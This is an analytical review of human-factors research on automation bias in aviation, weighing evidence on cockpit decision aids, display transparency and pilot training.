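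The table below shows the average number of correct responses. Some of the entries follow from Skitka's figures by subtraction.

| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although the same screen showed a correct gauge or map. These errors did not require years of experience or a store of familiar patterns.

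The students underrated the aid's accuracy. It was right 94 per cent of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but they put both figures at about 82 per cent. They still followed its instructions, even though they knew it made mistakes.

Even so, they did better overall with the aid than without it. With the aid, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked, or 0.13 per event, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed, or 0.52 per event. If those rates held, the aid would stop being worthwhile once it failed on about a fifth of events. That calculation counts every mistake equally, which may be fair for a student pressing buttons, but in an aircraft, shutting down the wrong engine could outweigh many small gains.

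Skitka found automation bias in people with no expertise, so it is hard to blame the bias on expert intuition. The pilots and students performed different tasks, so the results do not show that the two groups are equally prone to it. Mosier's main claim still holds, because she argues only that expertise is not enough to protect pilots. Her further claim that experience can work against a pilot needs more support. Researchers would have to show the same false warning to experienced and inexperienced pilots and find that the experienced ones more often remembered signs that were not there.

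Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule to study what goes wrong in people's thinking when they follow bad advice. The 56 engineering students in their first experiment had never used the system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check most of its diagnoses by opening two to four other readings.

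The results of their two experiments suggest three ways in which a person can come to follow a wrong diagnosis:

- failing to check all the relevant readings
- reading the contradictory information and deciding to trust the aid anyway
- looking at the contradictory information without taking it in

Mosier's call for more analysis best addresses the first. In earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues review, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who followed it had not checked it properly, and only a minority of those who had checked everything made the error. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Manzey had linked this to complacency, in which people stop watching an automated process closely enough. On this view, automation bias is largely a matter of where people direct their attention and has little to do with intuition.

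The other two routes are harder to reconcile with Mosier's account. In the first, a person weighs both sources and picks the wrong one, which involves some analysis. In the second, a person looks at a reading without taking it in, though to an observer they would appear to have checked it. This second lapse resembles the false coherence that Mosier attributes to experienced pilots, but it does not seem to require long experience.

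Pilots can also follow automation even when their physical senses contradict it. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave pilots aids for dealing with ice on the wings or the tail. The aids improved the pilots' decisions when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. An intuitive response to that physical cue might have prevented these errors. Automation bias can therefore displace both the intuitive judgment that naturalistic researchers admire in experts and the analysis that Mosier wants to add to it.

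The kind of experience people have with an aid seems to matter. In the earlier experiments, participants who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses unchecked. In their own second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected people more strongly than a run of correct advice. Airline pilots may use a system for thousands of hours and hardly ever see it fail.

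## Design and training: what the reviews recommend

Pilots have little reason to check a very reliable aid and get little practice at noticing when it fails. Mosier and Ute Fischer's advice on this problem begins with the part of a decision that an aid is meant to support.

### Front end and back end

In their 2010 review, Mosier and Fischer divided a decision into two phases. In the front end, people judge the situation by noticing a problem, searching for information, diagnosing the cause, and assessing the risk and the time available. In the back end, they choose a response. In the 2017 NASA report, Mosier and colleagues give examples of both. A front-end judgment may be as simple as seeing that there is too little fuel to reach the destination, or may require the crew to combine readings from several systems. In the back end, pilots may remember a response, look one up in a manual, adapt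 a familiar one, imagine what a response would lead to, or compare alternatives.

The two phases can go wrong separately. After the bird strike, a crew could carry out the left-engine checklist perfectly and still lose the better engine because they had misdiagnosed the problem. An aid for the front end has to help pilots find and combine information, while an aid for the back end supplies options or steps. The phases also need different training. A crew can rehearse an engine shutdown until it is automatic, but to practise diagnosis they need cases in which the readings conflict.

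In real decisions, assessing a situation and acting on it are not always separate steps. The fire commanders in Klein's studies often recognised a situation and its usual response together, and the United 232 crew could learn how their damaged aircraft behaved only by trying to steer it.

### A scheme for cockpit aids

The NASA report splits each phase into two stages and gives a lower and a higher level of support for each:

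| Stage | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Front end: noticing information | a general alarm | an alert specific to one system |
| Front end: combining information | a display that brings related readings together | a suggested diagnosis |
| Back end: choosing an action | a list of options | a command, such as "climb, climb" |
| Back end: carrying out the action | the system acts once the pilot agrees | the system acts on its own |

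The "degree of automation" rises as the level of support rises and as the support moves to a later stage. A high degree saves the pilot work and time, but usually somewhat reduces the pilot's awareness of what is happening. Automation errors also have more serious consequences when the degree is high, particularly the first time a person sees the automation fail.

The scheme helps explain what was missing in the bird-strike simulation. The fire message helped pilots notice a problem and the electronic checklist gave them a response, but neither helped them combine the readings from the two engines, which was the step they most needed to take.

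### Does it help to support the front end?

Mosier and colleagues advise designers to use "information automation", which selects and presents information rather than controlling the aircraft, to help pilots assess the situation. They reason that experts' decisions depend heavily on this assessment, and that pilots who take part in the diagnosis are better able to notice bad advice.

Their best evidence is Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, published as *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Twenty-seven pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, one had a status display showing where ice had formed, and one had a command display showing what to do about it. When the aid was wrong, both groups that had one performed worse than the group without, and wrong commands did more harm than wrong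 status information. The harm was also greater when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

The groups were small, but the experiment compared the two kinds of aid directly. It suggests that supporting the front end reduces the harm from bad automation. Some harm remains, perhaps because a diagnosis that points to only one familiar response works much like a command. In Mosier's own 1998 experiment, the false fire alert was front-end information, yet virtually all the pilots shut down the engine.

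Mosier and colleagues also cite a 2006 experiment by David Kaber and others on a task related to air traffic control. Participants understood the situation better and performed better when the automation helped them gather information than when it integrated and analysed it for them. But integration is part of the front end in the NASA report's scheme. The experiment supports aids that help people find information but casts some doubt on aids that offer a diagnosis.

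Researchers also often cite Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) in support of keeping people involved. Thirty people monitored targets, devised possible actions, chose one and carried it out, with different amounts of automation. While the automation worked normally, they benefited most from having the computer carry out the chosen action. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Performance was worse when person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

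These results do not support the front-end advice. People had a lower workload and better situation awareness when the computer selected the option, a back-end task, though their performance improved only slightly. Mosier and colleagues note that the experiment did not vary front-end automation or separate information automation from control automation. Yet elsewhere in the NASA report they cite it as evidence that front-end support is best for awareness.

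Research on flight planning gives their advice better support. The NASA report describes a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy in which an early suggestion from a computer biased pilots towards the suggested plan, even when it was poor. A pilot who sees an answer first may spend the remaining time checking it instead of studying the problem.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared AI recommendations with "continuous support" in a study of 32 professional pilots, who had to decide about diverting to another airport. Continuous support was meant to help pilots reason forward to a decision instead of backward from a recommendation. With it, they thought more about matters beyond the system's limits, though this forward reasoning could be disrupted. They decided faster when they had both kinds of help. Their comments suggested that designers should concentrate on helping pilots gather information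 quickly. This fits Mosier and Fischer's emphasis on the front end, but the study also suggests that a recommendation can be useful once pilots have the means to form their own view.

### Showing reasons and underlying data

When automation recommends an action, Mosier and colleagues want pilots to be able to trace the reasons for it. In 2009 Mosier had already asked for accurate systems that also let pilots check whether the data were consistent. The NASA report adds that an aid should make clear to pilots what it cannot detect, which might include birds or large animals on a runway.

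Pilots consistently like explanations, but it is less clear that explanations improve their decisions. The NASA report describes a 2016 study of an emergency landing planner in which pilots trusted the system most when it explained the logic of its recommendations and least when it gave no reasons. But more trust is not always an improvement when the danger is automation bias.

A 2015 study by Michael Dorneich and colleagues, also described in the NASA report, found that giving pilots a rationale affected their trust but not the quality of their decisions. When the automation's information was good, pilots trusted it with or without a rationale, but when the information was unreliable, irrelevant or late, a rationale increased their trust. An explanation may therefore reassure pilots when they ought to be suspicious. Under high workload, pilots also tended to accept the system's top plan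 even when information was missing and a better plan was available.

Simpler displays can also work well. In another 2015 study, pilots used three displays for a procedure on ocean flights. With the most automated one, which showed the least about how it worked, they made correct decisions, worked faster and reported less workload. The researchers still recommended that pilots be able to find the information needed to verify the system's reasoning. That seems a sensible compromise, since the data can be one step away without filling the main screen.

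A US Army study appears to be stronger evidence against transparency. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, gave 24 Army aviators a desktop simulation with four simultaneous tasks: responding to lights, following radio instructions, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. An automated system could take over any task when it calculated that the workload was too high. The transparent version added a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching automation on or off. The opaque version had only the switches. In some sessions the system suggested a handover and the aviator decided, and in others it took or returned control on its own.

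Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload and reduced situation awareness, and they recommend opaque displays for demanding phases of flight. Several of their published averages contradict that conclusion. The table below combines the voluntary and forced sessions. It also restores the original sign of the performance scores, which the researchers had reversed so that higher numbers would mean more workload.

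| Measure | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for responding to lights (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Understanding of the current situation, from 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Ability to predict what comes next, from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Workload as rated by the aviators, from 0 to 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |

Unless the published data are mislabelled, aviators with the transparent display multitasked better, responded better to the lights and were much better at predicting what would happen. They were worse only at understanding the current situation. All four differences were statistically significant, but the difference in self-rated workload was not. The reversed signs might explain why the researchers misread the performance scores, but they had not reversed the scores for prediction.

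The study is therefore poor evidence that transparency overloads pilots. It is also a limited test of Mosier's advice, because the panel showed reasons for the automation to take over a task but not the data behind a diagnosis of the aircraft.

Its result on handovers is clearer because its averages match its conclusions. Aviators scored 0.84 for understanding the situation when they controlled the handovers and 0.64 when the system imposed them. This supports Mosier and colleagues' advice to keep the pilot involved.

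### Prompting the right kind of thinking

Access to data is of little use to a pilot who sees no reason to look at it. Mosier therefore wants systems that support metacognition, the awareness and control of one's own thinking. A good aid would help a pilot recognise that a quick impression needs checking. In 2007 Mosier suggested that this might be the most important function of an adaptive decision aid. She thought pilots would need it most when they began a new task or changed context, such as when they switched from a visual to an instrument approach.

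She did not describe a working device, and it would be hard to build one. The NASA report suggests that systems could adapt to physiological signs of a pilot's state, but Vogl and colleagues say these signals are noisy and differ from person to person. They avoided the problem by calculating workload from the tasks on the screen. Even a perfect measure of workload would not show how a pilot was reasoning. An eye tracker can record that a pilot looked at an engine reading, but people sometimes look at contradictory information without taking it in.

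A more practical suggestion in the NASA report is that automation should flag actions that do not fit the flight plan or the current situation. At Strasbourg, such a system might have warned the crew that a descent of 3,300 feet a minute was far too steep for their approach. The computer would do part of the work of checking for consistency, but the pilot would still have to understand the warning.

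The report also recommends matching the format of a display to the thinking it requires. Pilots should be able to interpret pictures and symbols without analysis, and designers should avoid text and numbers where a pilot has to recognise something quickly. This advice is more even-handed than Mosier's 2009 paper, which concentrated on the false assumption that pilots could manage electronic systems by intuition. Mosier (2013), in *Judgment and Prediction*, was already more cautious, calling analysis "often" the most appropriate way to judge and predict in engineered settings, though she still regarded coherence as essential. Her later position leaves more room for displays that let pilots see an inconsistency at a glance.

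### Automation as a crew member

Mosier and colleagues compare good information automation to a sensible crew member who notices what a colleague needs to know and mentions it at a suitable time. Under their guidelines, the automation should communicate its goals and intentions, avoid overloading anyone, adapt to the situation and help the crew recover from unexpected events. The human remains responsible for safety and can override the automation.

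Much of this depends on timing. A pilot can request information, or the system can present it unasked, such as when the weather suddenly changes. Information that arrives too early may lead the pilot to settle on an interpretation too soon, and outdated information may be dangerous. During take-off and landing, the system should hold back anything irrelevant. Some alerting systems already suppress even engine-failure warnings at critical moments to avoid distracting the crew.

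The 2009 landing of US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River is an example of poor communication between automation and a pilot. The aircraft's systems were limiting how far Captain Sullenberger could raise the nose, but nothing alerted him to this, so he thought he had more control than he did. A pilot would expect a human colleague who was limiting the controls to mention it.

The comparison with a colleague also creates difficulties, because an aid that filters information has to select what is relevant. Mosier had earlier criticised systems that showed only what their designers thought necessary. A checklist that removed every irrelevant branch might have saved the Qantas 32 crew a lot of work, but it could have hidden a step they needed if the software's assessment of the damage was wrong.

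Making automation seem human may also increase trust for the wrong reasons. In experiments by Ewart de Visser and colleagues, people trusted automated agents more, and lost less trust after bad advice, when the agents looked and behaved like humans, for instance by apologising for mistakes. The participants were undergraduates, and Mosier and colleagues caution that experienced pilots may respond differently. If pilots respond the same way, an apology could lead them to keep trusting automation when they shouldn't.

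### What pilots need to learn

Mosier's training advice follows from her account of expertise. In 2009 she wrote that pilots must know how the aircraft's systems work and how the variables in them are related. They also need to know where the technology can mislead them, through confusing modes, hidden data or indicators that are not linked. The NASA report repeats the researcher Charles Billings's advice to teach pilots how systems operate as well as how to operate them. Practice with the controls alone would not have taught the first officer of American Airlines Flight 1400 that a stuck starter valve could cause an engine fire. He seemed surprised by the fire alert because he had not expected that connection.

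Her argument also implies that crews should routinely check that their diagnosis is consistent with the readings before taking an action they cannot easily reverse. With a fire warning, that would mean checking whether other indicators support it and comparing the two engines before shutting one down. The rule would be less useful if crews recited the check without thinking about the readings, since Mosier found in the bird-strike study that memorised steps could discourage pilots from gathering information.

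Pilots also need to practise switching between intuition and analysis. An instructor could take away the outside view during an approach, or introduce a fault that makes the displays disagree. But Mosier offers no tested programme for teaching this.

PsyPost's *Cognitive reflection linked to better decisions in aviation emergencies* reports a simulator study by Aoife Mohan, Boban Simonovic and colleagues. The study linked better decisions by pilots to cognitive reflection, the tendency to question a quick answer, which people need to solve the bat-and-ball puzzle. Simonovic concluded that training should take account of differences between individuals. But the link does not show that an airline can teach reflection, or that teaching it would improve a particular pilot's decisions.

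### When there is little time

Mosier recognises that all this checking takes time. In 2009 she asked how pilots could do enough analysis without becoming overloaded, and called this perhaps the most important research question. In her 2007 experiment, pilots searched less thoroughly under time pressure, so telling them to analyse more is unlikely to work in an emergency.

In some emergencies a command is the better aid. If two aircraft are about to collide, "climb, climb" gets a quick response, while a display for comparing the aircraft's paths could delay the pilot by vital seconds. Airlines and regulators may require pilots to put such warnings ahead of other information. Mosier and colleagues accept that every degree of automation trades speed against awareness and workload, and that no single design suits every task. Their preference for the front end makes most sense when pilots have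 time to use the information and a mistaken command would do more harm than a short delay.
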